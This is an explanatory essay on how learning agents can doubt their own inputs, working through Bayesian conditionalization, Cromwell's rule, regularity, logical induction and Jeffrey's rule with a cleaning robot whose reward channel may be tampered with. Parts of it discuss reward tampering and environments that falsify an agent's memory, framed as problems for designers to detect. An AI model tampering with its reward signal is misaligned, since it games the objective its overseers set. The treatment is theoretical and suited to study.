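# Learning Agents That Doubt Their Own Observations and Rewards

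## What does it mean for a learning agent to doubt its own inputs?

A learning agent takes in data about its surroundings, uses the data to revise its predictions, and chooses actions. Bayesian probability describes how the agent revises its predictions. The agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis and changes it by a fixed rule when evidence arrives. Reinforcement learning describes how the agent chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a number it receives at each step.

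The standard Bayesian rule assigns probability one to whatever evidence came in, and a standard reinforcement learner maximises the reward it receives, whatever produced that reward. But cameras can fail, and people or programs can interfere with a reward signal. Here, an agent doubts an input when it assigns a probability below one to the input being correct, or to its having arrived at all, and the word implies nothing about the agent's inner life.

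### The loop of actions and percepts

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare the standard agent to someone playing a video game. The player sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game amounts to a function from button presses to pixels.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses the usual notation. At step t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. The growing sequence a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 … is called the history. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action given the history so far. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, often with later rewards discounted.

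The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, an idealised learner that Marcus Hutter proposed as a theoretical standard for general intelligence. AIXI assigns an initial probability to each environment in an enormous class (roughly, all those whose percept probabilities a computer program can approximate from below) and picks the action with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture. No computer could run it exactly. Wyeth and Hutter call it a "Cartesian dualist" because the theory places the agent outside its environment. Percepts can change what AIXI does next, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this clean separation, with well-defined channels between agent and environment, as the typical assumption of single-agent reinforcement learning.

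Physical agents lack this separation. Demski and Garrabrant call them embedded because they are made of the same sort of parts as their surroundings and have no well-defined input and output channels. The wire that carries a robot's reward is an object in the room, so anything that can move objects there can in principle tamper with it.

### Priors, likelihoods and conditionalization

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, its probability for each hypothesis before the evidence arrives. It also needs likelihoods: the probability of the evidence E on the supposition that a given hypothesis H is true. Bayes' theorem combines them:

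P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The left side is the probability of H on the supposition that E is true. Conditionalization turns this supposition into learning: when the agent receives E, and nothing else, it makes P(H | E) its new probability for H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into two steps. The agent first sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with E to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor until they sum to one. If the agent found one remaining possibility twice as probable as another before the evidence, it still does afterwards.

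An earlier entry under the same title in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the process in a way that is more useful here. In the first stage, the probability of E rises from some intermediate value to one, which is not an inference. In the second, the agent infers how that change affects the probabilities of everything else. Bayes' theorem governs only the second stage. It does not cover whether E should have become certain, which depends on whatever delivered E.

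### A room and a reward channel

As a running example, suppose that designers want a robot to keep a room clean, and that a channel sends the robot a reward signal of 1 or 0. The room is clean with probability 0.5, and there is an independent 0.05 probability that someone has tampered with the channel. An intact channel signals 1 with probability 0.9 if the room is clean and with probability 0.1 if it is dirty. A tampered channel always signals 1.

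The robot receives a 1. There are four possibilities to update:

| Room | Channel | Prior | Likelihood of a 1 | Prior × likelihood | After the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Intact | 0.475 | 0.9 | 0.4275 | 0.814 |
| Dirty | Intact | 0.475 | 0.1 | 0.0475 | 0.090 |
| Clean | Tampered | 0.025 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Dirty | Tampered | 0.025 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.048 |

The products sum to 0.525, the probability of a 1 before it arrived. Dividing each product by that sum gives the last column. The probability of a clean room is now about 0.86. The probability of tampering has risen from 0.05 to about 0.095, because a tampered channel was certain to send a 1, while an intact one had only a 50% chance.

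After one signal, a robot that had never considered tampering would assign a probability of 0.9 to the room being clean, and the doubting robot's confidence is only slightly lower. Given tampering, the probability that the room is clean stays at 0.5, because a channel that always signals 1 carries no information about dirt.

The last two rows matter to the designers but, in the standard theory, not to the agent. A reinforcement learner that maximises its observed reward has collected a reward of 1 in all four rows. The fourth row can count as a failure only if the theory separates the observed reward from the true one, as models of corrupt-reward decision processes do.

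### Three things to doubt

The robot's uncertainty about the room is doubt about the state of the world, which standard Bayesian theory is designed to handle. Much of what researchers call uncertainty about rewards is also doubt about the state of the world. Ez-zizi and colleagues (2022) distinguish reward uncertainty, where rewards are drawn at random from a probability distribution, from state uncertainty, where noisy sensors or ambiguous observations leave the agent unsure what situation it is in. A gambler at a slot machine faces reward uncertainty because she does not know what the next pull will pay, but she does not doubt that the coins in the tray are her winnings.

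An agent can also doubt whether the sensor's report matches the state. In the example, this doubt takes two forms. The intact channel errs one time in ten, and if its errors are independent, repeated readings average them out. Repetition does not correct for tampering, because every further signal comes through the same bad channel. To represent doubt about tampering, the agent needs hypotheses that describe both the channel and the room, so the table has four rows instead of two.

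Those rows are easy to leave out. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) examines when an agent may update on a simple space of possible worlds and when it needs a richer one that includes how its observations came about, but even that analysis assumes that the observations are accurate. A channel's condition can also change over time, although it stays fixed in the example. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) discusses a case in which observations start out accurate, may become corrupt, and can later become accurate again.

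The remaining doubt is whether the agent's own record of the report is correct. The channel may have sent a 0 that a fault turned into a 1 on the way into memory, or the robot may have stored the 0 correctly and something altered the record overnight. So the evidence proposition itself, "the signal was 1", may be false.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, worked out what doubting its inputs would mean for an agent like AIXI. In their model, the environment writes the agent's memory, so the history stored there may be false. The agent's one check is to compare that history with its own policy, which it knows. If the policy would not have chosen the stored actions in response to the stored observations, the history is provably false.

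An environment can tamper with the history and still pass this check. Orseau and Ring describe one that lets the history grow for some number of steps, deletes half that many from the end, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats. Every stored action still fits the policy, and the number of alterations grows in proportion to the time elapsed. A trustworthy clock would reveal the missing steps. Even with one, they argue, some environments could falsify a reward-maximising agent's history infinitely often, because such an agent can stop exploring and settle into behaviour that the environment can compute. Orseau and Ring expect an agent that seeks knowledge for its own sake to do better, since its actions are harder to predict. They support these last claims with arguments and a stated caveat, not full proofs.

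Their firmest result about behaviour concerns an environment that resets the agent's memory to the same state after every step and rewards the agent only when its action differs from the one it took at the second step. A deterministic agent has the same memory each time, so it repeats that action and never gets the reward. An agent that picks at random between two equally likely actions gets the reward on half the steps in the long run. With more actions it gets the reward more often, because it is less likely to repeat the earlier one. An unreliable memory can therefore affect which policies are good, as well as which beliefs are true.

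### Certainty that later evidence cannot lower

Conditionalization handles this last kind of doubt poorly. Suppose E has probability one. Then "not E" has probability zero, and so does the conjunction of "not E" with any later evidence F. Conditionalizing on F divides the probability of that conjunction by P(F). If P(F) is positive, the result is still zero, so E keeps probability one.

The robot in the room has conditionalized on "the signal was 1". The next day, an engineer inspects the wiring and reports that the channel sent a 0, but a loose contact flipped it to a 1 before it reached memory. The robot can learn that the engineer made this report, but it cannot lower its probability that the signal was 1. It therefore has to conclude that the engineer is mistaken, and it would have to conclude the same about ten more engineers who gave the same report. If it tried to conditionalize directly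 on "the signal was 0", it would have to divide by zero.

Philosophers have found human versions of this problem. In one that Frank Arntzenius devised, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a traveller sets out for Shangri-La, and the guardians toss a fair coin to choose her road. If it lands heads, she goes by the mountains and remembers the journey. If it lands tails, she goes by the sea, but on arrival the guardians replace her memory of it with a false memory of the mountains. She knows all this in advance. The coin lands heads, and as she walks through the mountains she is certain that she is there. Once she arrives, she would have the same memory whichever road she had taken, so it seems her probability for the mountain road should fall to 0.5. But if she updates by conditionalization, she must remain certain. The conflict arises even though her memory is accurate, because it could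 have been false.

### Cromwell's rule and its limits

One apparent remedy is a familiar Bayesian principle called Cromwell's rule, which says never to assign a prior probability of zero or one to anything that logic does not settle. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley recommended leaving a chance of one in a million that the moon is made of green cheese, because someone who rules it out completely would not be persuaded even by astronauts who returned with samples of the cheese.

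For the robot, the advice applies to the tampering hypothesis, and it makes a very large difference over many signals. Suppose that the room and the channel don't change and that successive signals are independent given both. If the robot's prior for tampering is zero, it stays at zero whatever signals arrive, because each update multiplies it by a likelihood. After ten 1s in a row, the robot's probability that the room is clean is within about three parts in ten billion of certainty.

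If the robot instead starts with a prior of 0.05 for tampering, its probability for a clean room climbs to about 0.94 after three 1s and then starts to fall. Its probability for tampering is 0.23 after ten 1s and 0.95 after fifty, when its probability for a clean room is back down to 0.52, close to where it began. This rise in the probability of tampering seems right, because an intact channel in a clean room would produce fifty 1s in a row only about once in two hundred tries.

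None of this makes the robot less sure that it received fifty 1s. Cromwell's rule applies to the prior, so an agent can obey it and still become certain of every percept, as AIXI does. Wyeth and Hutter give 1/(i(i+1)) as one suitable weight for the i-th environment on the list. This leaves no environment at zero, but AIXI still treats the percepts in its history as fact.

Orseau and Ring start from a version of this agent whose memory the environment cannot access. Its environments are deterministic, and it learns by ruling out each one that fails to reproduce the history exactly, so a single wrong entry rules out the true environment for good. With a class of environments as rich as AIXI's, the agent can partly recover, because the class also contains a program that outputs the wrong entry at that one step and otherwise matches the true environment. That program is more complicated, so it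 starts with less weight under a simplicity-weighted prior. A smaller class may not contain it.

Even the cautious robot can permanently rule out tampering. A tampered channel never sends a 0, so if the first signal is a 0, the robot's probability of tampering drops from 0.05 to exactly zero. From then on it is in the same position as a robot that never considered tampering, and it cannot recover if it misread the signal.

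The designers could prevent this in two ways. They could let a tampered channel send an occasional 0, which removes the zero from the likelihoods but leaves the robot certain of what it received. Or they could keep the probability of "the signal was 0" below one. Strict coherence would require this second approach, because it demands that every possibility keep a probability above zero at all times, not only in the prior. Conditionalization violates strict coherence whenever it makes a contingent proposition certain, so the agent would also need another way to update, such as Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence.

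## Can every possibility have a probability above zero?

Philosophers use the term "regularity" for the requirement that every possibility have a positive probability. What it requires depends on what counts as possible. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, uses the possibilities that the agent has not ruled out, so a rational agent gives a proposition probability zero only if it is true in none of them. Others use logical possibility, so that only contradictions may have probability zero. Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, treats regularity as a schema, "if X is possible, then the probability of X is positive", in which "possible" can refer to different kinds of possibility.

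In *Varieties of Bayesianism*, Weisberg distinguishes Initial Regularity, which applies only before any evidence arrives, from Continuing Regularity, which applies at every stage of inquiry. Cromwell's rule for priors is close to Initial Regularity, but an agent that doubts its own inputs needs something more like Continuing Regularity.

### The bet that can only lose

The best-known argument for regularity is about betting. Bruno de Finetti treated an agent's probability for an event as the price at which the agent will either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The agent's prices are coherent if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees the agent a loss. De Finetti proved that prices are coherent exactly when they obey the laws of probability.

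In 1955 Abner Shimony and John Kemeny each pointed out that a coherent agent can still accept a bet that it could lose but cannot win. For example, the robot whose first signal was a 0 was left with probability zero for tampering, so it will sell, for nothing, a bet that pays a dollar if someone has tampered with the channel. The robot loses a dollar if someone has, and gains nothing otherwise. De Finetti's standard permits this because the loss is not certain.

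Strict coherence rules out the deal. *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events* (Flaminio, 2021) defines prices as strictly coherent if every combination of bets that would lose in some outcome would gain in another.

When there are finitely many possibilities, an agent whose prices obey the laws of probability is strictly coherent exactly when it gives each of them a positive probability. The robot's deal proves half of this, since the same free bet is available on any possibility with probability zero. For the other half, suppose that the possibilities w₁, …, wₙ all have positive probabilities p(w₁), …, p(wₙ). Let X(wᵢ) be the agent's net gain in wᵢ from some combination of bets. Each bet's price equals its expected payout, so the expected gain from the whole combination is zero:

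p(w₁)X(w₁) + … + p(wₙ)X(wₙ) = 0

If the agent loses in wⱼ, then p(wⱼ)X(wⱼ) is negative. The other terms must offset it, so at least one is positive, and the agent gains in that outcome.

The ways of dividing probability among three exclusive possibilities form a triangle, and along each edge one possibility has probability zero. Coherence allows every point in the triangle, but strict coherence rules out the edges. Flaminio proves the corresponding result for events that can be partly true.

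Easwaran replies that the argument for regularity assumes too much about prices. It treats an agent as willing to take either side of a bet at a price exactly equal to its probability, whereas he assumes only that the agent will buy below that price and sell above it. De Finetti's argument still works under this weaker assumption, because if a set of bets is sure to lose some fixed amount, one can shift every price slightly in the agent's favour and the set will still lose. The argument for regularity fails, because a seller who gets any positive price has a chance of gaining.

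On this view the robot can refuse to give the bet away even though its expected value is zero, because it still considers tampering possible. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) presents a similar theory of gambles, in which an agent always wants a gamble that might gain and cannot lose, whatever the probabilities.

It seems that a rational agent could refuse the bet in this way. But an agent that ranks its actions by expected value alone, and breaks ties at random, would sometimes accept it, so the betting argument still applies to that kind of agent.

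### The conflict with conditionalization

Once an agent conditionalizes on a contingent input E, such as "the signal was 1", it assigns probability zero to "not E", which is still logically possible. So one such input is enough to violate Continuing Regularity, if "possible" means logically possible.

Easwaran notes that regularity and conditionalization do not conflict if possibility is relative to the agent. Conditionalizing on E then removes every possibility in which E is false, and those that remain can all have positive probability. However, this approach treats the agent's certainty about its inputs as harmless. A robot with a corrupted memory would satisfy this version of regularity while being wrong about its own history.

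Designers who keep the logical reading can require regularity only of the prior and go on using conditionalization, but then the agent will never doubt an input once it has updated on it. If they want regularity at all times, they need a different update rule, such as Jeffrey conditionalization, which preserves regularity as long as each input leaves every alternative with a positive probability.

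They could also drop regularity and look for another way to recover from zeros. This requires probabilities conditional on events of probability zero, which often make sense even though the usual ratio definition leaves them undefined. In an example of Hájek's that Weisberg gives, someone picks a point on the Earth's surface at random. The probability that the point lies on the equator is zero, but the probability that it lies in the Western hemisphere, given that it lies on the equator, should be 1/2. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi therefore took conditional probabilities as basic and derived the unconditional ones from them.

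This also answers an argument for regularity that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms gave in 1980. They argued that an agent with a prior of zero for a proposition would refuse to believe it whatever the evidence. Easwaran replies that, with conditional probabilities of Popper's kind, such an agent can come to believe the proposition by learning something else that had probability zero.

Kemeny described a concrete version in 1955, and later authors generalised it. The agent keeps an ordered list of probability functions, the first of which represents its current beliefs. When the agent learns something, it removes every function that gave that information probability zero, conditionalizes the rest on it, and adopts the first remaining function as its new beliefs.

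Suppose the robot's first function gives tampering a probability of zero, its second gives it a probability of one, and only a tampered channel can send a 2. When a 2 arrives, the robot crosses out the first function and concludes that someone has tampered with the channel. But fifty 1s in a row would not make it suspect tampering at all, because the first function gives that run a small positive probability and so stays at the top of the list.

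Easwaran finds this sort of limitation tolerable because his examples of probability zero are propositions such as a dart's centre landing exactly on a given line. Someone who keeps disbelieving such a proposition isn't being stubborn if no one could ever observe evidence precise enough to support it. His defence doesn't apply to tampering, because ordinary signals can make tampering more or less plausible.

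The list also doesn't help the agent revise inputs it has already accepted. After the robot conditionalizes every function on "the signal was 1", they all give "the signal was 0" probability zero. If it then learned that the signal was 0, it would cross out the entire list. Easwaran himself suggests that giving up an earlier certainty may call for a theory of belief revision instead of conditionalization.

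### Infinitely many possibilities

Even before any evidence arrives, regularity is impossible with real-valued probabilities if there are uncountably many mutually exclusive possibilities. At most one of them can have a probability above 1/2, at most two above 1/3, and in general fewer than n above 1/n, since n of them would add up to more than one. Every positive real number is above 1/n for some n, so one could list all the possibilities with positive probability by going through n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, adding finitely many each time. Only countably many possibilities can be listed this way, so all the rest must have probability zero.

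Even a channel that sends only a 0 or a 1 at each step, forever, has uncountably many possible complete sequences of signals. If a fair coin is tossed forever instead, the probability that every toss lands heads is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, because the first n tosses must all land heads. The only real probability that satisfies this is zero, yet an endless run of heads seems no less possible than any other sequence.

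Lewis and Skyrms proposed using infinitesimals, which are numbers above zero but below every positive real number. Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s that adding them to the real numbers produces a larger system, called the hyperreals, that keeps the ordinary rules of arithmetic.

Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals cannot rescue regularity in the coin case. Suppose that someone tosses one fair coin every second, starting at second 1, and another fair coin every second, starting at second 2. Consider three events:

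- A₁: the earlier coin always lands heads.
- A₂: the earlier coin lands heads on every toss after its first.
- B: the later coin always lands heads.

A₁ requires one extra head, so P(A₁) = ½P(A₂). A₂ and B concern tosses of fair coins at exactly the same moments, so P(A₂) = P(B). B differs from A₁ only in when the tossing starts, so P(B) = P(A₁). Together these give P(A₁) = ½P(A₁), which is true only if P(A₁) is zero. The argument uses only simple arithmetic, so it also applies to infinitesimals.

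The obvious way to resist the argument is to deny one of the equalities. Ruth Weintraub (2008) argued that B is more probable than A₁. Howson (2016), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, objected that Williamson was wrong to treat the events as having the same structure. In the standard model of coin tossing, moving a pattern along by one toss leaves its probability unchanged, but in Howson's corrected version, which uses infinitesimals, this is not always true. Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument*, restated the argument in terms of these shifts and maintained that it still does not work.

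In *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability*, Parker replies that Howson's objection concerns set-theoretic representations of the events, and that the symmetry arguments still hold. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* extends the problem to simpler cases, in which moving a countable set of outcomes rigidly through space changes its probability.

Defenders of regularity can stay consistent by giving up the symmetry. It is harder to settle whether doing so is reasonable. It seems strange for the probability of an endless run of heads to depend on when the tossing begins, though the difference would be infinitesimal and no finite number of tosses could reveal it.

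Easwaran instead accepts that all three events have probability zero, but denies that this makes them equally likely. On his view, A₂ is more likely than A₁ because it includes every outcome in A₁ and others besides, while B is not comparable with either. These comparisons depend on the sets of outcomes, because the probabilities alone do not distinguish the events.

Easwaran also doubts that a physical agent could have hyperreal probabilities for ordinary propositions. Suppose that physical facts fix an agent's probabilities, and that real numbers describe all those facts. Then some function would have to map real numbers to hyperreals. Standard set theory without the axiom of choice cannot prove that any such function exists, and Easwaran thinks the link between an agent's physical state and its beliefs is not that complicated. He allows that his premises are open to dispute, and the argument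 applies only to Robinson's hyperreals, not to simpler systems of infinitesimals.

Weisberg reports a related complaint from Hájek, that the hyperreals are "ineffable" because the proofs that they exist give no way to single out the infinitesimal that is supposed to be someone's probability. Hájek also argues that some events may have no probability at all, and that a large enough space will force some probabilities to be zero. The point about events without probabilities relies on the axiom of choice, which a defender of regularity might hope to reject. Pruss shows in *Regular probability comparisons imply the Banach–Tarski paradox* that this wouldn't help, because anything like regular probabilities already implies enough of the axiom to cause the same problem.

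*Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2022) proves that for any fixed range of probability values, even hyperreal ones, some domains are too large to have a regular assignment. The proof doesn't rule out regular assignments if we can choose a richer system of hyperreals for each new domain.

The most developed theory in which every possibility has a probability above zero is the one Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers published in 2013. It gives every set of outcomes a probability, reserves zero for the empty set, and replaces the usual rule for infinite sums with one suited to infinitesimals. In a fair lottery with a ticket for every natural number, each ticket then has the same infinitesimal chance, and the chances add up to one. Ordinary probability theory cannot do this, because equal positive real chances would add up to infinity and chances of zero would add up to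 zero.

Even if all these objections failed, infinitesimals would do little for a learning agent. Any finite run of signals with ordinary positive likelihoods multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by an ordinary number, and an infinitesimal times an ordinary number is still infinitesimal. A robot with an infinitesimal prior for tampering would therefore satisfy regularity but never suspect tampering, however many 1s it received. Easwaran notes more generally that propositions this improbable can become credible only through evidence that was just as improbable.

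### Undecided sentences in logical induction

A probability can also fall towards zero over time even if no input justifies the change. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) studied this for a reasoner that is uncertain about mathematics. The reasoner starts from a set of axioms and receives theorems one after another from a slow process. Each day it assigns probabilities to sentences, including ones it cannot yet prove or refute.

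Garrabrant and colleagues treat these probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. This requirement is weaker than de Finetti's, which no reasoner could meet without working out all the logical consequences of its axioms at once.

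The non-dogmatism theorem concerns the values the prices settle on in the long run. A sentence's limiting probability is above zero if the axioms do not refute it, and below one if they do not prove it.

The proof describes a trader who would profit if the price of a sentence that the axioms do not refute sank to zero. She starts with one dollar. When the price falls below 50 cents, she spends 50 cents and gets at least one share. When it falls below 25 cents, she spends 25 cents and gets at least one more, and she continues in this way, always spending half of what she has left. She can never lose more than her dollar, but if the price sank to zero, she would buy an unlimited number of shares. Each share could still be worth a dollar, because the axioms never refute the sentence, so her possible winnings would also be unlimited. No trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the price must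 settle above zero. A trader who bets against the sentence in the same way keeps its price from settling at one, unless the axioms prove it.

The result holds only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if you take a logical inductor and set all its prices to zero on the 23rd day, leaving other days unchanged, it is still a logical inductor. So a logical inductor can break Cromwell's rule on any particular day. A Bayesian who conditionalizes could never recover from this, but a logical inductor can, because it need not get the next day's prices by conditionalizing the previous day's.

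A stronger theorem covers whole theories. If a program can list the sentences of a theory, and the theory is consistent with the axioms, the reasoner gives a positive limiting probability to all of them being true together, even if there are infinitely many. Without this guarantee, the reasoner could give each axiom of a theory a positive probability and still give the whole theory a probability of zero. There is also a lower bound for single sentences, which shrinks as the shortest program that prints the sentence gets longer. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that non-dogmatism is useful in practice because one can condition non-dogmatic beliefs on an undecided sentence, whereas conditioning dogmatic beliefs can cause problems.

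None of this gives the reasoner a way to doubt its inputs. It treats the theorems it receives as correct, and its probability for any proven sentence converges to one. Conditioning a logical inductor on a further sentence produces a logical inductor that treats that sentence as an axiom.

### What a designer can require

An agent's designers do not need to give every infinite sequence of signals a positive probability, because at any time the agent will have received only finitely many signals. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, makes a similar case for science. He argues that the infinite sequences of coin tosses that dominate the debate do not arise in practice, and that for problems that do, one can choose an ordinary probability measure that preserves "enough" regularity.

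A learner can be regular enough if it gives a positive weight to every hypothesis in a countable class. For AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter suggest giving the i-th hypothesis a weight of 1/(i(i+1)). These weights are all positive, and they add up to one because each equals 1/i − 1/(i+1), so everything cancels except the initial 1. The class can include every computer program, since programs are finite strings of symbols and there are only countably many of those. It needs to include hypotheses on which the inputs or rewards are false.

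Positive weights are not enough, since a single 0 eliminated the robot's tampering hypothesis despite its positive prior. Designers should also make sure that each hypothesis gives every finite sequence of signals a positive probability. Conditionalization then multiplies only positive numbers, so it can never reduce a hypothesis's probability to zero.

Suppose a tampered channel sends a 0 one time in a hundred. After an initial 0, the probability the robot assigns to tampering drops to about 0.001 instead of zero. If fifty 1s follow, it rises to about 0.55.

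The size of the prior also matters. In the earlier example of a tampered channel that always sends a 1, suppose the prior for tampering is one in a million, the chance Lindley left for the moon being made of green cheese. The robot would need 125 consecutive 1s before it considered tampering more likely than not, compared with 22 for a prior of 0.05. A positive prior allows the agent to come to believe in tampering, but if the prior is very small, the agent may act on false rewards for a long time first.

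## How does an agent update on an input it only partly trusts?

An agent needs an alternative to conditionalization to keep every probability above zero after each input, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed one. In his approach, an input can raise the probability of "the signal was 1" to, say, 0.95 rather than to 1. A simple rule then determines how the agent's other probabilities should change.

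### Jeffrey's rule

Take a partition, which is a set of alternatives E₁, …, Eₙ of which exactly one is true. The agent starts with a positive probability P(Eᵢ) for each alternative, and the input changes these to q₁, …, qₙ, which again add up to one. To find the new probability of some other proposition A, the agent needs one more assumption, called rigidity. It says that the input leaves the probability of A conditional on each alternative unchanged:

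P_new(A | Eᵢ) = P(A | Eᵢ)

By the laws of probability, the new probability of A is the average of its new conditional probabilities, weighted by the new probabilities of the alternatives. Rigidity lets the agent use the old conditional probabilities instead, which gives Jeffrey's rule:

P_new(A) = q₁P(A | E₁) + … + qₙP(A | Eₙ)

If one qᵢ is 1 and the others are zero, only one term remains, and the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization. If every qᵢ is positive, a regular prior stays regular, because any possible A overlaps with at least one alternative Eᵢ, which makes P(A | Eᵢ) and the term containing it positive. If an alternative Eᵢ has prior probability zero, the rule cannot raise that probability, because P(A | Eᵢ) is undefined.

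Jeffrey's best-known example is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. It looks green, but it could be blue or, much less plausibly, violet. Zhao and Osherson later gave this example to participants in an experiment, in *Updating beliefs in light of uncertain evidence*.

| Colour | Before the glimpse | After the glimpse | Chance of a sale tomorrow, given the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
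| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

Before the glimpse, the probability of a sale is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56. Afterwards it is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42. It falls because violet cloth sells best and the glimpse lowers the probability of violet from 0.4 to 0.05, without ruling out any colour.

The cleaning robot can treat its own memory the same way. Suppose it finds a stored 1 and assigns probability 0.95 to the channel having sent a 1. The room is clean with probability 0.862 if the signal was 1 and 0.1 if it was 0, so the new probability of a clean room is 0.95 × 0.862 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.82. If an engineer then reports that a loose contact flipped the signal, the robot can lower its 0.95 to, say, 0.1, and the probability of a clean room drops to about 0.18. The robot could not have made this revision if it had conditionalized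 on the signal being 1.

The rule also lets the robot keep considering tampering, which it ruled out for good when it conditionalized on an initial 0. If the robot instead gives "the signal was 0" a probability of only 0.95, the probability of tampering is still about 0.005.

Rigidity restricts what the agent can have learned. In the cloth example, the glimpse must affect the probability of a sale only through the colour. If the candle also showed that the cloth was frayed, the chance of selling it would fall whatever its colour, and the rule would give the wrong answer with this partition. The observer could switch to a finer partition, with cells such as "green and frayed" and "green and intact", but would have to notice the problem first. Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, argues that rigidity can also fail because a change in some beliefs gives grounds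 for changing conditional ones, as may happen when a sensor proves faulty. He concludes that conditioning methods are tools of judgment and not valid rules of inference. Some betting arguments support rigidity, but they apply to agents that know in advance how they will update.

### When the order of inputs matters

An agent that conditionalizes on two facts reaches the same probabilities whichever it learns first. With Jeffrey's rule, the order can change the result. Abram Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* gives an example with two abstract propositions. Suppose they are "the kitchen is clean" and "the hall is clean", and that the two rooms tend to be in the same state. One input sets the probability of a clean hall to 60%, and then another sets the probability of a clean kitchen to 60%.

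| | Both clean | Only hall clean | Only kitchen clean | Both dirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| After setting the hall to 60% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 24% |
| After setting the kitchen to 60% | 41.54% | 20% | 18.46% | 20% |

The starting table is symmetrical and the inputs are alike, but the final probability of being clean is 61.54% for the hall and 60% for the kitchen. Reversing the order of the updates would swap these figures. The room updated last ends at exactly 60%, and because the rooms are correlated, that update also raises the other room's probability.

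The effect is stronger when two inputs concern the same partition. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) describes a case in which the later input overwrites the earlier one. If two independent logs each make it 80% probable that the signal was 1, and the robot applies Jeffrey's rule to each figure in turn, it ends at 80%, as if it had read only one log.

Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that two Jeffrey updates commute, meaning their order makes no difference, exactly when neither update, made first, would change the probabilities of the alternatives in the other's partition. Demski's example does not meet this condition, because setting the hall's probability to 60% moves the kitchen's from 50% to 52%.

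### Virtual evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a different way to describe an uncertain input, which he called virtual evidence. The agent receives a likelihood λᵢ for each alternative, which says how strongly the input favours it, and multiplies:

P_new(Eᵢ) = λᵢP(Eᵢ) / (λ₁P(E₁) + … + λₙP(Eₙ))

The agent applies Bayes' theorem as if it had conditionalized on some event with these likelihoods, without having to say what the event was. In a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and their probabilistic connections, a programmer can add a node for the unspecified event and mark it as observed. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so 60:40 has the same effect as 3:2. If all the likelihoods are positive, a regular prior stays regular.

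In Demski's example, evidence of 3:2 takes the hall from 50% to 60%, as before. Applying 3:2 evidence to the kitchen as well then gives a symmetrical result:

| | Both clean | Only hall clean | Only kitchen clean | Both dirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule, hall first | 41.54% | 20% | 18.46% | 20% |
| Jeffrey's rule, kitchen first | 41.54% | 18.46% | 20% | 20% |
| Virtual evidence, either order | 42.86% | 19.05% | 19.05% | 19.05% |

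Virtual evidence updates give the same result in any order because they multiply the odds, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The Jeffrey updates went wrong because the two inputs, though both described as "60%", were not equally strong. The kitchen was already at 52% when its input arrived, so raising it to 60% required evidence of only 18:13.

Virtual evidence also lets an agent combine independent reports. If the robot starts at 50% and each of the two logs favours a 1 by 4:1, it ends with odds of 16:1 in favour of a 1, or about 94%.

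### What the input contributes

The 60% in Demski's example depends on both the input and everything the agent believed beforehand. According to Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap made this point to Jeffrey in letters in the late 1950s. Wagner thinks that people who object to order dependence usually combine two ideas. He accepts the first, that learning the same things in a different order should lead to the same beliefs. The second, which he calls "profoundly mistaken", is that an agent has learned the same thing whenever it ends up with the same probabilities for the alternatives.

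In 1978 Hartry Field found a way to separate the new information from the old. His method uses Bayes factors. The Bayes factor for one alternative against another is the new odds between them divided by the old odds. Field gave each alternative Eᵢ a weight Gᵢ, the geometric mean of its Bayes factors against all the alternatives, including itself, and showed that Jeffrey's rule is equivalent to

P_new(A) = (G₁P(A and E₁) + … + GₙP(A and Eₙ)) / (G₁P(E₁) + … + GₙP(Eₙ))

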